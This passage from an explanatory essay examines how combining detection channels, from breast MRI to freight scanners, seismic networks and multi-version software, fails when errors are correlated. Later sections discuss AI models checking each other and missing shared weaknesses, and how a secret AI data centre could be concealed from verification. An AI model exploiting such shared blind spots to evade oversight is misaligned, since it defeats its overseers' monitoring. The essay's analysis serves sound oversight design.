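DENSE also gives better evidence about harmful misses. Interval cancers occurred in 2.5 per 1,000 women offered MRI and 5.0 per 1,000 in the comparison group. Adjusting for women who declined the scan changed these rates to 0.8 and 5.1. MRI therefore found about four extra cancers for each interval cancer it prevented. As in the Swedish trial, some of the remaining extra cancers may have been harmless. BRAID does not estimate how many of its extra cancers were harmless, and its effect on deaths is still unknown.

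More women also need further tests. *Dense breasts and women's health* cites a meta-analysis in which adding MRI raised the share of women called back from 3% to 9.5%, and the share who had a biopsy from 3% to 6%. If those figures applied to the women in BRAID, there would be about four extra callbacks for each extra cancer detected. The freight service's second channel raises 237 false alarms per extra catch, mainly because contraband is hundreds of times rarer than cancer in these women. A medical channel can also harm patients directly. In BRAID, contrast-enhanced mammography caused 24 reactions to the injected agent, one of them severe.

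### Requiring channels to agree

Most false alarms under the any-channel rule come from shipments that only one channel flags. A k-of-n rule removes them by flagging an item only if at least k of the n channels do. For three independent channels with the same recall r, the 2-of-3 rule has

recall = 3r²(1 − r) + r³

The first term covers shipments that exactly two channels flag, and the second covers shipments that all three flag. Replacing r with f gives the false-positive rate if the false alarms are also independent.

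| Rule | Illicit shipments caught, of 100 | Lawful shipments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, strict | 70 | 5,000 | 1.4% |
| One channel, loose | 90 | 20,000 | 0.45% |
| Any of three, strict | 97 | 15,000 | 0.65% |
| Two of three, strict | 78 | 75 | 51% |
| All three, strict | 34 | about 1 in 8 years | 99.6% |

The 2-of-3 rule catches more than a single strict channel does and cuts false alarms by a factor of 67. The reduction in false alarms is fragile because it holds only if a lawful shipment flagged by one channel is no more likely than other lawful shipments to be flagged by another. Unusual but lawful cargo may well trigger several detectors. If a tenth of the lawful shipments flagged by each channel are also flagged by any given other channel, each pair of channels shares 500 false alarms instead of 25. The rule then wrongly flags between 500 and 1,500 shipments,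 and its precision falls from 51% to between 5% and 14%.

If the false alarms are independent across channels, the any-channel rule catches 19 more shipments than the 2-of-3 rule and adds about 14,850 false alarms, or 786 for each extra catch. It is better only if missing a shipment is worse than doing 786 extra reviews. Requiring all three channels to agree makes little sense for choosing what to review, since it catches 44 fewer shipments than the 2-of-3 rule and avoids only 75 false alarms.

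### When a system watches a thousand attributes

Requiring several matches gives less protection against false positives when there are many more attributes to check. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) imagines a system that checks each person against 1,000 attributes, such as places visited or payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute, the same as the strict channel's false-positive rate. The system flags anyone who matches at least 15.

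An innocent person matches five of the 1,000 attributes on average, and the number of matches approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of 15 or more matches is then 0.0226%, which gives about 226 false alerts in a city of one million innocent people. This probability is far higher than the chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance, which is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 in 10³⁵, because there are about 7 × 10³² ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000, and matching all the attributes in any one of these sets triggers an alert.

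The arithmetic is right, but Pollanen calls this a failure by a demanding standard, under which a system is unreliable once it is likely to flag even one innocent person. If a flag leads only to a review, 226 reviews per million people is a light load, far below the 5,000 false alarms from one strict freight channel. The usefulness of the flags depends on the number of genuine targets. With 100 targets and 70% recall, about 24% of the flags would be right, but with a single target, fewer than 1 in 200 would be.

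Pollanen also argues that every such system works for only a limited time because the amount of data keeps growing. In one example, a border system starts with 100 attributes, each with a 1% chance of an innocent match, and flags anyone with five matches. If the number of attributes grows by 50% a year and the threshold stays at five, the average innocent traveller will have five matches after about four years.

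Raising the threshold as the data grow can reduce false alerts. In the city example, doubling the attributes to 2,000 and the threshold to 30 would cut the expected false alerts from 226 to about 0.25. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* rejects this remedy because the monitored population would have to grow impossibly fast, but that misinterprets the paper's own formula. The "critical population" in the formula is the largest number of people the system can screen before a false alert becomes likely, so its growth is an improvement.

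A higher threshold may reduce recall, however. Genuine targets will still pass it if they match many of the new attributes, but if those attributes are unrelated to what the system is looking for, they add coincidental matches and the higher threshold excludes real targets. Pollanen's main results model only innocent people, so they cannot be used to distinguish these cases. They support a narrower warning that adding data is harmful when the data does not help to tell targets from everyone else but the rule still counts it.

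The figure of 226 also depends on Pollanen's assumption that each person's matches are independent, but someone who visits one place is likely to visit others nearby. Pollanen roughly estimates that 10,000 map cells covering a city could be equivalent to only 64 independent ones. This dependence does not change the average number of matches, but it makes very high counts more common, so there would be more false alerts. Pollanen also had no operational surveillance data to test the predictions against.

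His example of unequal monitoring is more worrying in practice. Two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and the system flags anyone who matches at least three of 100 attributes. Each attribute has a 0.5% chance of matching an innocent resident in the lightly monitored neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the heavily monitored one. The lightly monitored neighbourhood gets about 1,400 false alerts, and the heavily monitored one gets about 32,300. This is partly because the system counts every match equally, even though innocent matches are four times as likely in the heavily monitored neighbourhood.

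### Weighing each channel's evidence

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived a rule that gives each channel's result its proper weight. It extends the odds form of Bayes' rule. A flag from channel i multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, rᵢ / fᵢ, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by (1 − rᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ). If the channels are independent for both illicit and lawful shipments, all these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

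log final odds = log initial odds + sum of log(rᵢ / fᵢ) over channels that flag + sum of log((1 − rᵢ) / (1 − fᵢ)) over channels that do not

The service should review the shipment if the final odds exceed C_FP / C_FN, which is the cost rule from the previous section written as odds.

At the strict setting these factors are 140 and about 0.30. If only one of the three channels flags a shipment, the odds that it is illicit are about 1 to 786. With two flags the probability is 37%, and with three it is 99.6%. Because the channels are equally good, the sum depends only on the number of flags, so the rule becomes a k-of-n rule, with k set by how bad a miss is compared with a review. The service should require two flags if a miss is as bad as 750 reviews, but one flag is enough if a miss is as bad as 1,000.

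Counting flags goes wrong when channels differ. Suppose all three still have 70% recall, but one wrongly flags 0.05% of lawful shipments and the other two each wrongly flag 10%. A shipment that only the precise channel flags has about 1 chance in 65 of being illicit. One that only the two imprecise channels flag has about 1 chance in 680. A 2-of-3 rule would send the second shipment for review but not the first.

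The weighted rule is the best possible one when the error rates are known. Three channels can produce eight patterns of flags, and a rule determines which patterns to review. Each pattern has a ratio of illicit to lawful shipments. The weighted rule puts the patterns with the highest ratios first, which catches the most illicit shipments for a given number of false alarms.

Even this rule discards information if each channel reports only yes or no. A score just below the threshold counts the same as a very low one, although three scores just below it may together be more suspicious than one flag. The service can avoid this loss by adding the log-likelihood ratios of the scores. Even adding the raw scores helps. With the bell curves used earlier, catching 97 illicit shipments this way takes about 50,000 false alarms with one channel, 2,300 with two and 80 with three. The any-channel rule needed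 15,000 false alarms to catch as many with three channels. The figure of 80 depends on the channels' errors being independent and on the bell curve holding even for extremely unusual lawful shipments. Few real detectors' scores will meet these conditions exactly.

### When the weights are wrong

The service may not know its channels' error rates well. Reviews of flagged shipments give a good estimate of the false-positive rate, but illicit shipments are so rare that the estimate of recall may be based on only a few dozen examples. Small errors in these estimates matter little because the weights are logarithms. If the true false-positive rate is 1% instead of 0.5%, the correct weight of a flag falls only from 4.9 to 4.2.

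An unnoticed channel failure is more dangerous. Suppose one of three strict channels stops detecting anything and nobody notices. The any-channel rule still catches 91 of 100 illicit shipments because the other two channels still work. At a cost ratio of 750, the weighted rule still requires two flags, so both working channels must flag a shipment, and recall falls to 49%. The service is treating the lack of a flag from the broken channel as evidence that the cargo is lawful. If the service knew about the fault, it would drop that channel from the sum, accept a single flag from either of the others, and also catch 91.

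Summing two channels can also give wrong results when their readings are related. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) simulates a uranium enrichment plant that secretly makes 1 kg of highly enriched uranium during about one shipment in five. Inspectors observe the time between shipments and the plant's average power use. Both readings vary widely because customers order different enrichment levels and delivery speeds. The secret work raises power use by 1% at most.

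Multiplying the time by the power gives the energy used for a shipment, which shows a diversion far more clearly than either reading alone. At each enrichment level, this energy has a standard deviation of 0.03 units, and a diversion adds 0.19. Yılmaz and colleagues compared a test that modelled the readings jointly with three that monitored them separately and raised an alarm when either crossed its threshold. Over 1,000 simulated runs, only the joint test detected the diversion with a reasonable delay. The test had a good model of normal production in these simulations, but the result shows that two readings can be suspicious together even if each looks normal alone.

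### How the nuclear-test-ban network combines its stations

The network that monitors the world for nuclear explosions uses weighted evidence on a large scale. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the body preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, lists 293 certified stations of a planned 321. Seismic, underwater-sound and low-frequency-sound stations detect the energy of an explosion, while others collect radioactive particles and gases. A computer program has to work out which signals from the first three kinds of station came from the same event. Analysts then review the program's list of events, most of which are earthquakes.

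The older program, Global Association, searches a grid of points on the Earth for groups of detections that could share a source, using many parameters that people have to tune. NET-VISA, a machine-learning system, estimates how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and place, and how often it records noise as a detection. It then searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections. It scores each proposed event by comparing how probable the detections are if the event happened with how probable they are if it did not.

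Stations that detect nothing also affect the score. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (2026) explains that most stations in this sparse network record no signal from a weak event, so the pattern of missing detections helps experts judge whether a proposed event is plausible. A missing detection is a reason to doubt the event if the station is sensitive and nearby, but it means little if the station is distant.

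The two programs ran on the same detections from July 2018 to July 2019. NET-VISA found 86% of the events in the analysts' final list and the older program found 70%, so the share of events missed fell from 30% to 14%. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports a similar reduction of 60% from earlier work. False events did not become more common. The analysts' final list did not include 53% of NET-VISA's events, compared with 56% of the older program's. Since both programs used the same data, the improvement came from the way NET-VISA combined it. The comparison cannot count events that the analysts also missed.

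The final list uses a kind of k-of-n rule, because an event must have signals from at least three primary seismic stations and meet other requirements. Arora, Arora and colleagues tested a version of NET-VISA that applied these official criteria while building its own list. This version proposed far fewer events than the ordinary one, but it also missed more of the events in the final list. A strict count can discard a real event that weighing the evidence would have kept for an analyst to examine.

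NET-VISA also uses the history of earthquakes at each location, so it might miss an explosion where earthquakes are rare. When Arora and colleagues made all locations equally likely, the system found more real events but also many spurious ones. Strong evidence can easily outweigh the location history. North Korea's 2013 nuclear test had an event score of 821.5, and its unusual location contributed only −12.7. A weak explosion that few stations detected would have less evidence to offset that penalty.

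The treaty organisation introduced NET-VISA cautiously. From January 2018, analysts reviewed the older program's list first and then looked at additional events from NET-VISA, which amounted to an any-channel rule for two programs using the same data. Over the next three years or so, the analysts' full list had 4.6% more events than in the preceding period, or about seven more a day. In 2025, the member states' technical working group approved replacing the older program's list with NET-VISA's as the analysts' starting point. The approval covers provisional operations, since the treaty has not entered into force, and people still review the events.

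The approved version also changes how NET-VISA estimates its error rates. The earlier version recalculated many of them every week from the previous 60 days of reviewed events, and faults in recent data could disrupt the training. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes using five to ten years of data for more stable estimates. But a long average responds slowly to change, so if a station loses sensitivity, NET-VISA may continue to treat a lack of detections there as evidence that no event occurred.

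## Checking whether the channels fail independently

Multiplying the channels' miss rates gives the right answer only if the channels miss shipments independently, and real channels rarely do. For two channels with miss rates m₁ and m₂,

chance that both miss = m₁m₂ + covariance

The covariance is how often the two channels miss the same shipment minus how often they would if they failed independently. It is zero if the channels are independent, positive if they tend to miss the same shipments, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

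The two miss rates limit the joint miss rate but do not determine it. The joint rate is at most the smaller of m₁ and m₂, because every joint miss is also a miss by the better channel. It is at least zero, or m₁ + m₂ − 1 if that is larger. For two strict channels that each miss 30%, the joint rate could be anything from 0 to 30%, including the 9% given by the product rule. Adding more such channels does not lower the upper limit, because even ten of them might all miss the same 30%. Even exact recall figures for each channel guarantee only that the combined recall is at least that of the best channel.

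### A shared cause sets a floor

A common cause is a single fact or fault that makes several channels miss the same item. Suppose the scanner's software compares each X-ray image with the declared contents, and the records check relies on the same declaration. A convincing false declaration could then make both miss the item.

Suppose a tenth of each channel's 30% miss rate comes from such a cause. Then 3 in 100 illicit shipments get past every channel. Each channel also misses 27 of the other 97, or 27.8%, and these misses are independent. For n channels,

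chance that all n miss = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.278ⁿ

The table also shows what happens if a third of each channel's misses have a shared cause. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause.

| Channels | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, if a tenth of misses are shared | Missed by all, if a third are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
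| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5.1% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 3.0% | 10.0% |

If all the channels share a tenth of their misses, ten channels together still miss 3% of illicit shipments, about 5,000 times the rate expected if they failed independently. Adding more channels would not bring the rate below 3%. This dependence would be easy to overlook because the correlation between two channels' misses is only 0.07, where 1 means that they always miss the same shipments.

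A shared cause this small hardly affects whether the third channel is worth adding, since the channel still catches 5.4 more shipments a year, rather than 6.3. Overlooking the shared cause matters more when the service reports how much it misses, because the true figure is almost double the one it calculated. The service should also try to remove the shared cause before adding a fourth channel. Removing it, so that the channels miss those 3 shipments no more often than any others, would catch 2.9 more shipments and add no false alarms. A fourth channel would catch only 1.5 more and add 4,900 false alarms.

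### Programs written separately still fail together

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few ordinary programs should make one extremely reliable system.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on 1,000,000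 random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a trusted reference program.

Each program was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right in 99% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, their separate failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

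Each common fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities, so similar backgrounds do not explain the shared faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical methods rather than the specification.

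The result angered supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis, its leading advocate, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had measured only a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers. They said a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own later six-version experiment, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

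*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The critics had published no failure rates for their six versions and had not tested them for independence. NASA had since run 20 versions, developed by a method similar to the critics', on 921,000 cases and also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that reported this.

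Knight and Leveson made the stronger argument about independence. Their critics may still have been right that stricter development would weaken the dependence, but neither side had a controlled comparison that tested this.

The experiment also showed that redundancy can be worthwhile even when failures are not independent. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for a single version to 0.00004 for a majority vote among three. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that these are averages. Some sets of three did considerably worse than some single versions, which matters because an operator has to rely on one particular set.

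*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the screening tests. Across 1,000,000 cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures traced back to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

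Voting helped here as well, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three. But the benefit was very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible sets of three, 11,844 never failed. The remaining 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. An operator who picked three programs at random would have had roughly a one in three chance of getting a set that sometimes failed.

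### Unequal difficulty is enough to create dependence

Teams that never communicate can still make related errors, because some items are harder than others for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, turned this idea into a model. In terms of freight, let θ(x) be the difficulty of shipment x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen detector of a given type would miss it. If two detectors are developed separately, the chance that both miss x is θ(x)². Averaged over all illicit shipments, this gives

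chance that both miss = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product rule. A variance is never negative, so the product rule is too optimistic unless every shipment is equally difficult. Littlewood and colleagues consider equal difficulty so unlikely in real problems that they would always expect some positive dependence.

Suppose half of the illicit shipments are easy to detect, and each scanner misses 10% of them. The other half are hard, and each scanner misses 50%. Each scanner then misses 30% overall. Both scanners miss 1% of the easy half and 25% of the hard half, which averages 13%, rather than the 9% we would get if their misses were independent across all shipments. Their errors are independent within each half, but a miss by the first scanner makes the shipment more likely to be a hard one, which raises the chance that the second scanner also misses it from 30% to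 43%.

Unequal difficulty alone does not set a floor on the miss rate. Ten such scanners would miss only 0.05% of illicit shipments, although that is about 80 times the figure for independent channels. A floor appears only if some shipments have a difficulty of 1, meaning that no detector of that type can ever catch them. The common-cause model above is the case where 3% of shipments have a difficulty of 1 and the rest are equally difficult.

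Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to detectors built by deliberately different methods. What is difficult for method A may be easy for method B, so each method has its own difficulty function:

chance that both miss = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, this covariance can be negative. Suppose the shipments that are hard for the scanner are easy for the records check and vice versa, with the same miss rates of 10% and 50%. Both channels then miss 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, of every kind of shipment, which is less than they would both miss if they failed independently.

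Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. The more modest practical result is that combining two methods leaves fewer joint misses than using either one twice, provided that different cases are difficult for each method and their average miss rates are the same. With five detectors and three methods to choose from, the best plan is to divide the detectors as evenly as possible among the methods, in a two-two-one split.

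The condition about average miss rates matters. In the example above, adding a second scanner leaves 13% of illicit shipments undetected. Adding a records check that misses half of them, hard and easy alike, leaves 15%, even though the check is independent of the scanner. The service should therefore compare joint miss rates rather than choose the most different channel.

The advantage of diversity also depends on the any-channel rule. Suppose three channels each detect a different third of the illicit shipments. The any-channel rule catches all of them, while a 2-of-3 rule catches none, because no shipment gets two flags. Three identical channels would all detect the same third and catch it under either rule.

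### Several models reading the same data

AI makes it easy to get more readings of the same data. A service could send every X-ray image to five models from five companies and flag a shipment if any of them finds something suspicious. The models would all be reading one channel, like the five experts who read Yerushalmy's chest films. They would all miss whatever the X-ray doesn't show, and they might also miss the same visible signs.

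*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes are, using two public datasets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

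According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion about more capable models. Its measure of similarity corrects for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Some of the similarity among the best models could come from errors in the answer key, since good models will agree on a right answer that the key marks wrong. But the finding also fits Eckhardt and Lee's model, because a better AI model makes fewer random slips, and most of its remaining errors are on hard items.

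These results also matter when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had some models grade the answers of others. Every grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. If the freight service uses a second model to look for shipments that the first one missed, finding none may only mean that both models have the same weakness.

However, the percentages do not translate directly into miss rates. Kim and colleagues checked whether two models' wrong answers matched on questions that both had got wrong. A detector that either flags a shipment or passes it has only one way to miss, so two detectors that miss the same shipment always give the same wrong answer. The service needs to know how often two models are wrong about the same shipments.

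In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and recorded which tests each program failed. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

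Correlated errors also limit what an operator gains by averaging many models' scores. If the errors of any two estimates have correlation ρ, then N estimates are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between different small models that were estimating unknown quantities. At that level, 30 estimates are worth 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.69. Larger models and other tasks will have different correlations, but the formula shows how quickly the benefit runs out.

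Voting can even do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though with 15 models some of those answers were probably lucky. Unlike someone answering a quiz, a detection service using the any-channel rule doesn't have to work out which model to believe, but it raises the false alarms of all 15 models.

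A model for planning purposes appears in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). It gives each model j a hidden score for each item,

Z_j = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ_j

where U is common to all the models, ξ_j is particular to one of them, and both follow the standard bell curve. A model errs if its score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. U represents how hard the item is for models in general, so difficulty varies by degrees and need not divide items into the possible and the impossible. If each of the freight service's detectors misses 30% and ρ is 0.5, three of them together miss about 10% of illicit shipments, and ten miss about 2.3%. The service would have to estimate ρ from its own cases.

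Buying from several vendors only partly protects against shared failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Channels that have different data can also fail together. If the same base model reads both the X-ray images and the shipping records, a weakness in that model may cause misses in both.

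### Whether redundancy makes people slacken

Adding a channel can also change how people run the existing ones. After the September 11 attacks, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. Hiring more guards raises the chance of hiring one who is working with the attackers, each guard may rely on the others to stay alert, and managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

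*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines Sagan's model of the second effect. In this model, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Two guards with a 60% chance each would together stop 84% of attacks, but five with a 15% chance each would stop only 56%, and six would stop none.

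Bunn accepted that guards affect each other's performance, but showed that the collapse depends on subtracting a fixed amount. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the total peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a reduction of 5%, it climbs to nearly 100%. Larger groups may also make individual guards more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and they might fight if they had more support. No public data showed how strong any of these effects were, so Bunn proposed measuring them in mock attacks.

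Other responses to Sagan were also mixed. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three effects. Because this was a simulation, it shows only that the effects follow from its assumptions and doesn't supply the missing data.

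For the freight service, slackening would have to be severe to outweigh the benefit of another channel. Adding a third independent channel to two strict ones reduces the number of illicit shipments caught only if recall falls from 70% to below about 55% on all three. The people who maintain the detectors, set their thresholds and review their flags can become less careful. A manager might skip a scanner's recalibration because the records check should catch whatever the scanner misses. Supporters of N-version programming made a similar argument openly. Knight and Leveson note that Avizienis had suggested combining versions might reduce the need to test each one. Cutting back on such work uses up the protection that the extra version was meant to provide, and it is most dangerous if the versions also fail together.

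### How to audit the channels

An audit should begin by tracing each channel's data back to its origin. Suppose a customs database, a commercial risk score and a shipping register all seem to confirm that a cargo is harmless. If all three copied the exporter's declaration, the service has counted one source three times. The same mistake can exaggerate suspicion. Two independent flags at the strict setting raise the probability that a shipment is illicit to about 66%, but if the second flag repeats the first, the probability is still 1.4%.

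The next step is to list what the channels share after the data arrive, including vendors, base models, training data, software libraries, maintenance staff and the people who label the examples. Training labels deserve particular attention because a records check trained on shipments that the scanner caught will learn to recognise the kinds of shipment the scanner already finds. Auditors should also check whether one person could disable or mislead several channels, since smugglers may create a common cause of failure on purpose.

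Such a list will not reveal every connection, so the service also has to count how many known illicit shipments both channels miss. Suppose it has 200 such shipments and runs both channels on each.

| | Records check catches | Records check misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner catches | 107 | 33 | 140 |
| Scanner misses | 33 | 27 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

Nogueira and colleagues give a simple test for a table like this. If the channels miss F₁ and F₂ of T cases, independence predicts F₁F₂ / T joint misses, with variance

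F₁F₂(T − F₁)(T − F₂) / (T²(T − 1))

If the channels failed independently, we would expect 60 × 60 / 200 = 18 joint misses, with a standard deviation of about 3. The 27 observed joint misses are about three standard deviations above that, so the channels are almost certainly dependent. The service should plan for the observed joint miss rate of 13.5% rather than the 9% given by the product rule.

Sorting the cases by type can help explain the excess joint misses. Suppose half of the 200 shipments were in containers that mixed several customers' goods, and each channel missed 45 of these and 15 of the others. If the channels failed independently within each group, we would expect 20.25 joint misses among the mixed containers and 2.25 among the rest, or 22.5 in total. The difficulty of mixed containers therefore explains about half of the excess, and the auditor should look for another shared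 cause of the rest. Littlewood and colleagues recommend that regulators use a similar calculation to limit the reliability an operator may claim, because dependence within each group will usually make the true joint miss rate even higher.

This test works only if the known cases come from sources other than the two channels being audited, such as tip-offs, seizures further along the route, or planted test items. If the service knows about shipments only because at least one of the channels flagged them, the table cannot contain any joint misses. Two independent channels would then appear to complement each other, because the table would show no joint misses where the formula predicts about 10.

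A table that shows no excess joint misses is weak evidence of independence. If a tenth of each channel's misses had a shared cause, the service would expect 21 joint misses among 200 cases instead of 18, a difference well within chance. It would need about 1,500 known cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that much dependence, but only 100 illicit shipments pass through in a year. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace experiments.

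With 21 joint misses in 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 7% to 16%. If a miss would be disastrous, the service should plan for the upper end, with 16 in every 100 illicit shipments getting past both channels, until more cases justify a lower figure.

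## Choosing channels when the target tries to hide

A smuggler, unlike a tumour, may learn which shipments get caught and change the next one. Average recall is then a poor guide because it is measured on the past mix of cases, and smugglers who know where detection is weakest will send their goods that way.

Suppose illicit shipments can arrive by sea or by road, and 90 of the 100 currently come by sea. The scanner at the port covers only sea freight, while the records check covers both routes. Each channel catches 70% of the illicit shipments it covers, and the two are independent, so by the product rule they catch 91% of those arriving by sea. The records check alone catches 70% of those arriving by road. The service can afford to add a team of search dogs, a third independent channel with the same recall, but only on one route.

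| | Recall by sea | Recall by road | Average recall, if 90 of 100 come by sea | Recall if all smugglers pick the weaker route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dogs | 91% | 70% | 88.9% | 70% |
| Dogs at the port | 97.3% | 70% | 94.6% | 70% |
| Dogs on the road | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Average recall is higher with the dogs at the port. But if all the smugglers then switch to the road, the service misses 30 of 100 shipments, compared with 9 if the dogs are on the road. The service catches more with the dogs on the road whenever more than 23 of the 100 shipments travel that way.

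Detection against an adaptive target should be judged by worst-case recall, the lowest combined recall on any route. In the example, even a perfect detector at the port would leave worst-case recall at 70%, while a poor detector on the road, with 30% recall, would raise it to 79%. Actual recall may be higher, because some smugglers will keep using the sea if lorries cost more or if they don't know about the dogs. Whatever mix of routes smugglers choose, actual recall can't fall below the worst case, provided the service has identified every route and measured recall on each one correctly. A route can also be a style of packing or a corrupt official.

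### Why channels should rest on different traces

An evader can also defeat several channels with one act, such as forging a declaration they all rely on. The service needs channels that detect different traces, so that removing one trace leaves the others.

A secret AI data centre leaves several traces. It uses a lot of electricity, its owner has to buy chips, its cooling equipment may be visible from above, and the people who build and run it know that it exists. Hiding one trace can make another stronger. For example, spreading the computers over many ordinary buildings makes each building harder to spot in satellite images and power records, but it also involves more staff and landlords, any of whom might report it.

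The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, made this principle a rule. Its inspectors leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material while they are away. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes a backup, which is another device of a similar kind, from a dual system. In a dual system, two devices cover each plausible diversion path, and they must be functionally independent and "not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". The glossary's examples are two different types of seal, or seals combined with surveillance.

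Covering each plausible path protects the weakest one, and requiring that the two devices not be vulnerable to the same tampering prevents one act from defeating both. The agency also applies what amounts to an any-channel rule, accepting the result only if both devices worked, both sets of data support the operator's declarations and neither device shows signs of tampering. The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary still recommends dual measures where nuclear material is difficult to verify, but its entry no longer explicitly states the requirement about common tampering.

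The IAEA compares whole streams of information in a similar way. It checks what a state reports against its own inspection findings and other material, such as news reports and information from other states (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). To go undetected, a false declaration therefore has to agree with evidence the state does not control. Krawec suggests researchers could soon build a similar database of public information about AI. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware is much less feasible for now because it would need an international authority with the power to demand it.

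### Six layers for verifying agreements on AI

An international agreement on AI might limit which systems developers can train, or require safety tests before release. Verifying compliance would be hard for any detection system because a state could devote enormous resources to evasion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance when the rules cover work that uses thousands of AI chips for months.

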